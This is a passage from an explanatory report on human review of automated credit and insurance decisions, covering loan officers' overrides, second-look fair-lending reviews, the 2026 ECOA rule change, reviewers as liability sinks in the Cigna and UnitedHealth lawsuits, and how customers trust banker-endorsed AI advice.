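
Other losses grew, from CNY 1,324 to CNY 1,718 on borrowers with other debts and from almost nothing to CNY 603 in peak hours. Officers accountable for defaults may have trusted their own judgment more and worked harder on each file, leaving them more tired at busy times. The loss when an officer had fallen behind also grew, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation.

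The study had no comparison group of officers whose evaluation stayed the same. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, which could also have reduced favouritism. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the officers' average contribution rose after their evaluation changed. The results support paying officers for loan quality as a way to reduce favouritism, but they don't show that it makes officers better than the AI overall.

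### When discretion is worth having

The evidence from car loans and trade credit seems to conflict. Underwriters did worst on the most complex car loans, while suppliers who could adjust the algorithm's output with a slider did best with the most opaque customers. Lenders tend to treat both as "hard cases" and send them to a person, but complex loans and opaque customers are hard to assess for different reasons.

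A complex case has many recorded facts that interact. For example, an applicant might have a past bankruptcy, a high income, an old car loan in good standing and a new one at 120% of the car's value. A model trained on thousands of similar files will usually weigh these facts better than a person. In an opaque case, the facts that matter are missing from the file. A shop owner may have few recorded debts and no published accounts, so a lender could learn more by calling her main supplier than by analyzing the data further.

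Sending applications close to the cut-off to an analyst makes sense only if she can learn something new about them. If she just rereads the file that the model scored, she will probably add errors on the applications where the model's score gives the least guidance. A lender would do better to send her applications where an important fact is missing or unexplained, or where the reasons listed for the model's recommendation do not support it.

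A loan officer needs time to get useful information from an applicant. The officers in Zhejiang had half an hour with each one, which a lender can afford for a loan of CNY 160,000 but hardly for a small credit card limit. For the smallest loans, a lender may do best to let the model decide and spend the money saved on review on correcting bad data.

Loan officers' pay affects whether they use the information they gather. At the US bank that introduced a volume bonus in 2005, officers appeared to ignore unfavourable soft information that they had probably gathered. Holding officers accountable for defaults gives them a reason to act on such information, but it could also make them too cautious, because a default counts against the officer who approved the loan, while nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

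The advantage from soft information may also be temporary. Trade creditors in the 2019 paper had already lost it when assessing private firms with social media accounts, because the model could use data from those accounts too. Loan officers who improved on a model's decisions may no longer do so after the lender gives the model new data, such as transcripts of the officers' own interviews.

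## Second-look review of loan denials as a fair-lending safeguard

Lenders can also use human review to check that they treat similar applicants alike. In a second-look review, an employee rechecks applications marked for denial, usually before the denial letters go out. The reviewer looks for errors and for signs that the lender would have treated a similar applicant of another race or sex better. To find unequal treatment, the reviewer must also read the files of approved applicants.

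### Why regulators wanted second looks

By the early 1990s, public data showed that US mortgage lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants more than twice as often as white applicants. The data left out credit histories, so lenders could reply that the groups differed in creditworthiness. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information for about 3,000 applications made in 1990. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Munnell, Tootell and colleagues reported that lenders denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. A gap of about 8 percentage points remained after they adjusted for differences in finances and property.

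The study first appeared in 1992 and was immediately controversial. Critics found errors in the data and argued that it still omitted facts that lenders had seen, so the 8 points are not a precise measure of discrimination. The economists' explanation was at least as influential as the 8-point estimate. Most applicants of any race had some flaw in their file, which gave lenders a lot of discretion, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook the flaws of white applicants.

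The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the FDIC and four other US regulators issued in 2009, gives an example of unequal treatment. A lender finds a court judgment on a white couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the court has since cancelled it and approves their car loan. The same lender finds adverse information on a minority couple's report and turns them down without asking about it. Each decision looks reasonable in its own file. The agencies regard the difference in treatment as unlawful even if nobody at the lender intended it.

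Regulators wanted lenders to catch such cases themselves. According to *Give denied loans a second look* (1994), an article in the ABA Banking Journal, a key part of the new approach to fair lending was the expectation that banks would adopt second-review programmes for mortgage applications that had failed initial underwriting.

### How to carry out a second look

A lender can design its own procedure, but it makes sense to copy what examiners do when they look for discrimination. Doing so takes four steps.

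1. The reviewer picks out marginal denials, meaning applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified.
2. She compares each one with approved applicants who had similar or worse qualifications.
3. She looks for strengths that might outweigh the weakness, for missing information that the applicant could supply, and for another product the applicant might qualify for.
4. She reverses the denial, or records why the applicants' results differ.

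Marginal applicants can include people whose scores are not close to the cut-off. The FDIC procedures include people whom a lender refused unusually fast and people about whom it failed to take reasonable steps to get information. In one example, an applicant's debt payments take up 50% of her income, above the lender's guideline of 36%, but she may have savings that could pay off some of the debts, or part-time earnings that the lender left out. A reviewer who reads only the denials with scores just below the cut-off will miss her application.

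The third step can also do harm. The agencies call it steering when a bank makes exceptions for white applicants who narrowly miss the standard for an ordinary mortgage but offers Black applicants a more expensive loan instead. In that case, the second look finds Black applicants "another product" but adds to the inequality.

#### A denial at 590 and an approval at 580

Suppose a bank has a cut-off score of 600, and these two people apply in the same week:

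| | Denied applicant | Approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Black | White |
| Credit score | 590 | 580 |
| Main weakness | Three late payments, two years ago | Three late payments, two years ago |
| Cause | Illness | Redundancy |
| What the loan officer did | Accepted the model's recommendation | Phoned, heard about the redundancy and asked for an override |

A reviewer who opens only the first file finds a score below 600, an accurate credit report and a correct reason in the draft letter. She confirms the denial, which did meet the bank's policy. She would reach the same conclusion about every applicant for whom nobody made an exception.

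The reviewer sees the unequal treatment only when she searches for applicants the bank approved with scores below 600. The model would have refused both applicants, so the difference came from the loan officer's phone call. The denied applicant's file does not mention his illness because nobody asked him about it.

This comparison gives the reviewer a reason to phone him and ask the same question. If his explanation is as good as the other applicant's, the bank needs a convincing reason to treat him differently. The comparison does not prove that the bank should approve him, because the other applicant might have had larger savings or a smaller loan.

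### What examiners look for

US bank examiners make similar comparisons on a larger scale. They sample denied applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a comparison group, and keep only the marginal cases. For each reason for denial, they rank the denied applicants and call the best qualified one the benchmark. Any approved applicant who appears no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap", which the lender must explain.

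Before comparing applicants, examiners also correct for any help the lender gave to one but not another. Suppose the lender counted a white applicant's short-term overtime, which lowered his debt ratio to 42%, and approved him. It refused a Black applicant with a ratio of 46% without counting her overtime, which would have lowered her ratio to 41%. Under the procedures, examiners use the 41% figure, which makes her the stronger applicant even though she was weaker on the lender's figures.

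If the lender uses a scorecard, examiners concentrate on overrides. They find the lowest score at which the lender approved anyone from the comparison group (580 in the invented example) and look at denied applicants from protected groups with that score or higher. They then ask whether the reason for the exception would also have applied to those applicants.

Lenders can acceptably explain an apparent difference in treatment in several ways. Two underwriters may reasonably disagree about applicants with different strengths and weaknesses. A lender may approve an otherwise unqualified white applicant because he is related to an important customer, provided it does such favours without regard to race. Examiners are more sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the underwriter can point to a specific fact behind it. They should not accept a legitimate reason that the lender thought of afterwards,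 so the fourth step of a second look, recording the reason at the time, is worthwhile.

#### What a lender gains from its own review

The FDIC procedures don't require a lender to run second looks, and not having them is never a violation in itself. A lender with strong preventive measures may get a lighter examination. For example, if a lender denied more than 150 applicants from a protected group, examiners would normally read 75 to 150 of those files, but they can read only 75 if its preventive measures are strong.

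Examiners can skip more of the work if the lender has done a self-evaluation, a study of its own files. The study must cover the same product and group as the examination and include decisions from the previous two years. Examiners first check whether the study compared files with each other. Later they check, among other things, whether the lender recorded the help it gave applicants and whether it asked the people responsible to explain any differences. A bank would fail the first check if its reviewers only confirmed that denials met policy.

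The privilege rules may discourage a thorough review. Lenders can keep the results of a self-test confidential, but the test must create new information, for example by sending people who pose as applicants. A second look mostly uses existing loan files, so its findings would probably count as a self-evaluation, which lenders must share with examiners. A bank that records unexplained overlaps and doesn't correct them has created evidence that can be used against it. It can avoid this by reviewing denials before it sends the denial letters, while it can still change the decisions.

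#### When a second look becomes favouritism

Under the procedures, a lender may limit second-look reviews to applicants from protected groups, as long as it only applies its ordinary standards evenly. If the lender says the programme exists to apply different standards for one group, examiners treat the statement as overt evidence of discrimination.

This rule is hard to follow when the reviewer can phone applicants and ask for more documents. If she does that for every Black applicant marked for denial but for none of the white applicants, the bank has given one group extra help. Reviewing all marginal denials avoids the problem but costs more. Selecting files at random from every group would be cheaper.

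### What a second look misses

The reviewer sees only applications that reached a decision. An applicant whom a loan officer discourages on the phone may never apply, and one who waits weeks for a reply may withdraw. Examiners therefore treat a much higher rate of withdrawn or incomplete applications among a protected group as a warning sign. They may count an incomplete application as a denial if the applicant never answered a question that would have given the lender a reason to refuse. A lender could include such applications in its second looks to reach some of the people who gave up.

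Second-look review of denials also misses unequal pricing. If a bank approves two similar borrowers but charges one of them a percentage point more, neither appears among the denials. A second look may even shift inequality from denials to pricing. When a reviewer approves a previously denied applicant at a higher interest rate, the approval counts as a success, but someone would have to compare prices to learn whether the rate was fair.

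The reviewer may also repeat the first decision. She usually works for the same employer, knows that a colleague and a model have both recommended denial, and applies the same written policy. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives little reason to expect her to be more suspicious of a recommendation because it is discriminatory. By checking the same file against the same standard, she can catch a typing error, but she will generally miss an unfair exception.

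#### How a second look can widen the gap

Uneven help can enter at the second stage just as it does at the first. Suppose a bank is about to deny 10% of its white applicants and 20% of its Black applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. A reviewer then reverses 30% of the white applicants' denials. What happens to the gap depends on how many of the Black applicants' denials she reverses:

| Share of Black applicants' denials reversed | White denial rate afterwards | Black denial rate afterwards | Gap (points) |
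|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 14% | 7 |
| 15% | 7% | 17% | 10 |
| 10% | 7% | 18% | 11 |

If *D* is a group's denial rate before the second look and *r* is the share of its denials that the reviewer reverses, the gap narrows only if

*D*(Black) × *r*(Black) > *D*(white) × *r*(white)

In the last row, the programme helps people in both groups but widens the gap between them. This could happen if white applicants are easier to reach by phone during office hours, or have a better idea of which documents will persuade a bank.

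The law does not require equal denial rates, and a reviewer who reversed correct denials just to close the gap would make new mistakes. But a bank that reports only the total number of reversals can't tell which row applies to it.

Like any override rate, the share of denials a second reviewer reverses does not show how well she reviewed them. It would be more useful to report what she found when she compared denied applicants with approved ones. For example, among 500 marginal denials, she might find 40 where an approved applicant was no better qualified. If the bank reversed 10 of these, documented a good reason for 25 and could not explain 5, an outsider would learn much more from these figures than from the 10 reversals alone.

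### Whether discretion widens racial gaps

A second-look review adds human discretion to a process that may already have too much. Whether that is wise depends partly on how discretion has affected racial gaps in other settings.

Second-look review now seems to do fairly little to make US mortgage lending fairer. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo compared underwriters' decisions with the recommendations of automated systems and found that credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the difference in denial rates between racial and ethnic groups. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and they concluded that risk factors missing from their data accounted for at least part of it. The automated systems did not use race, but they recommended approval less often for minority applicants because those applicants had lower scores and higher debts on average.

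The remaining gap is much smaller than the 8 points in Boston, though the two studies cover different places and decades. Automated underwriting may have reduced it by leaving less room for uneven exceptions. Stricter enforcement and second looks may also have reduced it, and comparing two periods cannot separate these causes. Even a one-point gap would mean 5,000 more denials if 500,000 Black applicants sought mortgages in a year.

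Discretion seems to have mattered more in the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from financial technology companies that processed applications automatically, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. The lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so fear of default is a poor explanation for the gap before automation.

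Automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve firms far from their branches, so not all of the increase came from removing biased employees. A second look would have done little for a firm that a bank was too busy to serve, because there was no denial to review.

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that made expensive short-term loans. The company assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random, and some examiners were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore estimate the profit on borrowers who got a loan only because their examiner was lenient. If immigrants in this group were more profitable than the other borrowers in it, the examiners must have been setting a higher bar for immigrants. The study found this kind of bias against immigrants and older applicants.

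The company judged its examiners by a short-term measure of loan performance, and the bias disappeared on that measure. The examiners seem to have done what the company rewarded, at the expense of its long-run profit and applicants who were good risks but short of cash. A second examiner with the same incentive would probably have confirmed their decisions. Dobbie and colleagues estimated that a model trained to predict long-run profit could have raised profits and removed the bias.

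These studies are consistent if discretion does the most harm where rules are loose or the employer rewards the wrong thing. A mortgage underwriter who must justify any departure from an automated recommendation has less opportunity to favour anyone. This supports a narrow second look, in which the reviewer compares files and records reasons, and is evidence against simply asking a second person whether an applicant deserves a loan.

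### Second looks by software

Software can do part of this work by finding the approved applicants most similar to each person marked for denial and showing them to a reviewer. This automates the second step of the procedure, which is slow by hand, and leaves the decision to a person. It works only if the differences are in the data, and a loan officer's phone call may be recorded only in a note.

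A lender could also send its denials to a second model that uses different data or that a developer has adjusted to narrow gaps between groups. If the second model predicts that an applicant will repay, the lender approves the loan or reads the file again. This review aims to correct the first model's standard, whereas comparing files tests whether the lender applied its standard evenly.

A second model can only add approvals, so a higher approval rate does not show that it selects applicants well. The lender could also add approvals by lowering its cut-off, which would be less expensive. To show that the second model is better than a lower cut-off, the lender would have to compare the applicants the model approves with the same number of applicants just below the old cut-off, and find that the first group repays better.

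*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) used data from a large online lending platform and found that a traditional model would have turned down many more of the platform's borrowers. The borrowers who benefited most from the platform's model had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. The study is only indirect evidence for rechecking denials, because the platform supplied the data and the study compared two complete models. It also doesn't establish how a second model would affect racial gaps at a bank with different customers.

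### What changed in the law in 2026

US lending law has long recognised two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a second look mainly helps detect the first. Disparate treatment means that a lender treats similar people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule, applied to everyone, excludes one group more than others without sufficient business justification. For example, the FDIC procedures describe a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000, which may exclude more minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live.

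A second look would not expose that rule, because the reviewer would find that the lender had refused everyone who asked for $50,000 and would confirm the denial.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from the regulation it writes under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the earlier text dated from 1977 and had changed little since. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies across the government to stop using disparate impact. CFPB (2026) published the final rule on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July.

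Under the revised rule, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the Act prohibits neutral practices only if a lender intentionally uses neutral criteria as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which protects people whom a second look never reaches. It bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. A bank can therefore no longer set up such a programme to give minority applicants an easier standard on review.

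#### Where disparate impact survives

The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* points out that the Fair Housing Act still covers loans secured by homes, and that the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015. The housing department had proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal would not overturn the Court's decision.

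State laws can also go further than federal law. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions that take race into account (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Two lawsuits challenge the federal rule change. Fair-lending groups and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination filed the first in Washington in May 2026. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models, so it also has a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the new rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves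 Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The new rule was still in force on 8 November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*, 2026).

#### What examiners ask now

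The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026) contains new questions for examiners, issued in the month the rule took effect. Several concern things a good second look would check, though none is about second looks themselves. Examiners must find out how often employees override underwriting criteria, whether they document their reasons, and whether the lender monitors overrides for unequal treatment. They also ask whether the lender's pay schemes reward approvals or refusals, and whether it conducts self-evaluations.

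In a separate module on models, examiners ask whether the lender tests its models for fair-lending risk and whether it evaluates their performance separately for protected groups. Without disparate-impact liability under the Act, it is less clear what consequences a lender would face for not doing the separate evaluation.

The FDIC has changed less. The appendix to *Fair Lending*, in the August 2025 edition of the FDIC's examination manual, still permits second reviews in the same terms as in 2009. It omits the old section on disparate impact in credit scoring, and its sections jump from C to E.

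#### Whether lenders still have a reason to bother

Lenders still have good reason to compare files after the removal of disparate impact, because two applicants with the same weakness and different outcomes raise a question of disparate treatment, which remains unlawful for every kind of loan. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) describes the lender's risk as shifting from statistical outcomes to how it makes and documents decisions. On that view, a reviewer's notes about why one applicant got an exception have become more valuable.

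The case for a second model is weaker. Lenders used to have a legal reason to look for an equally accurate model that excluded fewer people from a protected group, because a claimant could point to such an alternative in court. For car loans and credit cards, lenders no longer have that reason under federal lending law, though they may under state law. Without a legal reason to look, a lender would need to expect a profit from the extra customers.

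Enforcement may matter more than the wording of the rule. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB, in its spring 2026 report to Congress, said it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Direct evidence would include a loan officer's racist email, but not the kind of evidence a second look produces, such as the denial of an applicant with a credit score of 590 when one with a score of 580 was approved. A lender that ran second looks mainly to satisfy the CFPB could reasonably conclude that the agency is now less likely to look for such evidence.

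The lender would be taking a risk, however, because applicants can still sue over unequal treatment, generally within five years under the Act. A loan denied in 2026 could lead to a court case in 2031, when different officials may be running the CFPB. The lender would then have to explain from its old files why it phoned one applicant and not the other.

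## Who carries the blame when a reviewed decision is wrong

An applicant who is denied credit will normally sue the lender, not the employee who signed the denial, and the lender may have to defend that decision five years later. Some researchers nevertheless expect the reviewer of an automated decision to take the blame for mistakes that other people built into the system. The best-known lawsuits in finance only partly support this prediction. The plaintiffs sued the companies, and two insurers are in court partly because they told customers that medical staff would decide claims.

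### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure over which she had limited control.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full and concluded there was too much water. They shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, a newspaper ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were acting on wrong information. Managers had also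 kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. Suppose software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to make the final decision. She may be legally accountable for it, though she may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

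The argument depends on whom an injured patient can most easily sue. To win against the developer, the patient has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which can be very expensive. The product liability law in England and Wales dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software that comes without hardware. Suing the doctor for negligence is easier. Her employer usually pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only after she is found to have been at fault.

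*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even if she pays nothing. It also argues that developers who face no liability have little reason to improve their software beyond what is profitable. Both papers base their arguments on how the law works and the incentives it creates. Lawton and colleagues do not count cases in which a doctor has taken the blame for an AI's mistake.

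### Which reviewers fit the description

A liability sink needs a person who is visible and has formal authority over the decision but little practical control over it. Reviewers in lending and insurance differ on all three.

| Reviewer | Visible to the customer | Authority to change the decision | Practical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director who signs denials in batches, as alleged at Cigna | Yes, if she signs the letter | Yes | Little, if she opens no files |
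| Analyst who reviews card applications near the cut-off | Usually not | Yes | Depends on her time and information |
| Loan officer at the European bank with a fixed cut-off | Yes | No | Some, by changing the data |
| Loan officer at the company in Zhejiang | Yes, she meets the applicant | Yes | A lot |

The medical director is the best example of a reviewer who may be blamed unfairly. The loan officer in Zhejiang had enough time and freedom that it would usually be fair to hold her responsible for her decisions. If the officer at the European bank told customers that she could not overrule the program, they would probably blame the bank instead of her.

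A reviewer can be blamed for a wrong decision only if someone discovers the error, which is less likely in credit and insurance than at a nuclear plant. A meltdown makes the news and someone has to explain it, but a wrong denial usually stays hidden because most patients don't appeal and a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay.

A medical director who reviews insurance claims may have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did. They had to act quickly because the reactor was overheating. Her time pressure comes from her employer, and she could refuse to sign files she has not read, although she might lose her job. If she signs a batch of 50 unread denials, she bears some responsibility, even if she could not have known which ones were wrong. She is a liability sink only if she also takes the blame that belongs to the people who designed the batches and set her targets.

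### The company usually answers to the customer

The Cigna plaintiffs sued two Cigna companies and none of the doctors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the plaintiffs want the company to return money it gained and to stop denying benefits through PxDx, its code-matching system. An individual doctor could not return the company's money or end its use of PxDx to deny benefits.

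Lawton and colleagues have in mind a hospital that uses another company's software. Cigna developed PxDx itself, and UnitedHealth bought the company behind nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care. Customers of either insurer therefore don't have to choose between suing the reviewer's employer and suing the developer. A bank that buys credit scores from an outside agency is more like the hospital, because the bank and the agency can each blame the other for the mistake, much as SCHUFA did.

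The legal claims also differ from a negligence case, in which the patient has to show that the doctor decided badly. The Cigna and UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that the doctors did not really decide at all. They can therefore use the reviewer's lack of control, which makes it unfair to blame her, as evidence against the company.

### What the reviewer risks

Patients can still sue a reviewer personally. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a former winery employee sued two Cigna companies and a Cigna medical director over treatment for his throat condition. The director seems to have reviewed the request without an automated recommendation, so the case is not evidence that automation makes such suits more likely.

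The UnitedHealth plaintiffs named three companies and "Does 1–50", placeholders that they could in principle replace with the names of people or other companies. Reviewers may also have to give evidence. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to identify the staff behind 300 patients' denials and the members of its internal AI review board, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to question people who had more control over the program than the reviewers did.

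A reviewer may have more to fear from her employer than from a court. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* describes a complaint alleging that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model, whether or not patients needed more care. If so, the company punished employees for disagreement that could have corrected wrong predictions.

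A lender may instead blame the reviewer for agreeing with the AI. The company in Zhejiang began to evaluate officers on the default rate of the loans they had approved, which presumably included some that the AI had recommended. An officer who followed bad advice from the AI would then have a worse record, while its developers might face no consequences.

These examples do not show how often reviewers are penalized for automated decisions. Employers rarely publish disciplinary records, so such penalties could be common with little public evidence of them. It is reasonable to predict that individual reviewers in finance serve as liability sinks, but there is still no good evidence that they do.

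### A signature that changes which rules apply

A company can benefit from a nominal reviewer even if nobody blames her, because her signature can put a decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK successor. A regulator may refuse to count a token signature as human review, but someone must first discover that the reviewer only signed off on the decision.

Lawton and colleagues describe a similar reward in medicine, where developers can get software to market more quickly and cheaply if they present it as support for a clinician instead of as a diagnostic tool. In both cases, the benefit depends on having a person in the process, and regulators can check that the person is there much more easily than they can check what the person does.

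### When a promise of human review creates liability

The Cigna and UnitedHealth rulings show that the same signature can also increase a company's legal risk if the company has told customers in writing that medical staff will decide.

#### Cigna's discretion

An employee benefit plan can give its administrator discretion to interpret the plan's terms, and US courts normally accept any reasonable interpretation. *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), a note by the insurance broker NFP, explains that Cigna relied on this discretion to defend its use of its PxDx system. Cigna also said that it informed the doctor and the patient whenever it used the system.

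Judge Drozd rejected this defence. According to Courthouse News, he called it an abuse of discretion for Cigna to read the plan as requiring a medical director only to push the button. He did not have to decide whether PxDx was accurate, because letting even an error-free algorithm decide in place of the doctor would violate the plan's terms.

The promise helps only patients who can link their denial to the algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California required an injury "fairly traceable" to the challenged conduct, so the three patients whose denials had not gone through PxDx could not sue over its use.

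Cigna would still have faced part of the case if it had left the medical director out of its plans. The other surviving claim rests on California's rule about who may deny care. According to NFP, the judge held that federal benefits law did not expressly override that claim.

#### UnitedHealth's coverage documents

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs faced an obstacle unrelated to AI. Medicare law normally requires patients to complete a four-level appeals process before they go to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) waived the requirement, partly because delay could cause patients harm that later payment would not repair. The plaintiffs had also alleged that UnitedHealth made the process futile by issuing another denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paying the few claims that reached the late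 stages, so that no case got a final decision a court could review.

The other obstacle was the Medicare Act, which overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Five of the plaintiffs' seven claims failed because they would have regulated matters that federal standards already cover. The other two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, survived because the court needed only to read the insurance documents and decide whether UnitedHealth had complied with them. According to the Star Tribune, Judge Tunheim called this a matter of "basic contract principles".

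UnitedHealth's lawyers raised a serious objection in UnitedHealth Group's *Letter from Defendants* (2025). They pointed out that Medicare already regulates the form, content and accuracy of these documents. They argued that if state law also allowed damages for breaching them, insurers could face different consequences in different states, although Congress wanted a uniform national scheme. They said courts in similar cases had accepted this argument. Tunheim did not change his ruling, but an appeals court could disagree with him.

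The insurer's promise also affected which records the plaintiffs could get. Chipman and Graham explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) that the court allowed discovery because the allegations focused on whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises. Records from before the insurer used nH Predict could therefore help show whether clinicians had stopped making the decisions.

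It is less clear how much compensation a broken promise of this kind warrants. If a careful doctor would also have ended a patient's nursing coverage on day 16, the patient lost the doctor's judgment but no care he was entitled to. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence more than a year after the deadline. This defence generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would effectively change a regulator-approved price.

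#### How far the effect reaches

Neither court has found that a company broke its promise, so the rulings establish only that patients can sue on this basis. A cautious insurer might still respond by improving its reviews or deleting the sentence about physicians. Deleting it would help less in California, where the law requires a clinician anyway, but in Medicare Advantage it might remove the basis for the only claims that survived.

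Refused borrowers are in a weaker position than patients. A patient has an insurance policy that describes how the insurer will decide, but a refused borrower usually has no contract with the bank. She could complain about unequal treatment or not being given reasons, but she would find it harder to complain that nobody had really read her application, unless the bank had told her that somebody would.

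### Why customers accept advice with a banker's name on it

A human reviewer can also make customers more willing to accept a recommendation. Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested this with investment advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). They trained a model on about a million personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. They then asked 27 bankers to judge ten loans each, before and after seeing the model's risk assessment, and let the bankers make the final decision.

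The bankers took the task seriously. Their final recommendations matched the model's only 70% of the time, and they earned €10 if a recommendation the researchers picked at random was correct. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's.

Next, the researchers offered the advice to customers who visited two branches in late 2021. Each customer had €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest, once without advice and once with it. The analysis covers 130 customers in three groups. One group received the AI's advice, and another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. The third received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

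Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without. The effect was larger for risky loans. Not mentioning the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers seem to have responded to the banker rather than to the combination.

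In this experiment, following the advice helped customers because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45% higher in the group with the banker and the AI. They averaged the logarithms of payoffs, which gives a lot of weight to very low payoffs. If 8% of decisions had changed from losing €100 to keeping it, the average payoff would have risen by only €8, but this method would also have produced a gain of about 45%.

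A follow-up online experiment helps explain the result. All 87 participants in the analysis received identical advice and heard that it was right about 70% of the time. The half who also heard that a banker was involved followed the advice about 7 percentage points more often. Participants on average expected a banker to be right less than 70% of the time, so the difference did not come from a belief that bankers were better at prediction. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement increased what Yang and colleagues call emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser.

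The advice was the same, so the banker's effect on its quality cannot explain the difference online. A banker who approved every recommendation without reading it might therefore inspire just as much trust, as long as customers did not find out. Yang and colleagues warn that involving a person could lead customers to rely too much on poor advice.

The effect may not carry over to denials. The savings bank's customers were free to ignore the advice, and the banker earned more by being right. A patient whose claim is denied wanted it approved, knows that the insurer saves money by refusing, and often has a doctor who disagrees. A physician's signature on the denial might make him angrier instead of reassuring him.

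If a doctor's signature does reassure patients, the most important effect would be fewer appeals. If signatures deterred appeals against 1% of the 4.1 million denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024, there would be 41,000 fewer appeals and, assuming the usual success rate, about 33,000 fewer reversals.

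## How review can be designed and tested

A company that wants reviewers to catch more of a model's mistakes can change how the reviewers work and plant known mistakes in their queue to test whether the change helped. Official guidance covers working methods much more than testing.

The most detailed European guidance is the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, so its recommendations do not bind banks or insurers. Much of the evidence in the guidance comes from medicine, aviation and public administration. In May 2026, the EDPS also published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the law firm DLA Piper considers useful for companies too.

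### Judging the file first

A reviewer can record her own decision before the software shows her its recommendation, and then revise her decision if she wants. If she has already written that a patient's infection justifies a longer stay, a recommendation to end his coverage will conflict with her note.

The EDPS describes radiology workflows of this kind. It also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and became significantly less accurate when the AI suggested a wrong reading. The experiment shows the harm that judging first is meant to prevent, but it did not test whether judging first prevents it. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who made their own prediction first did slightly better, although the researchers attributed this to learning.

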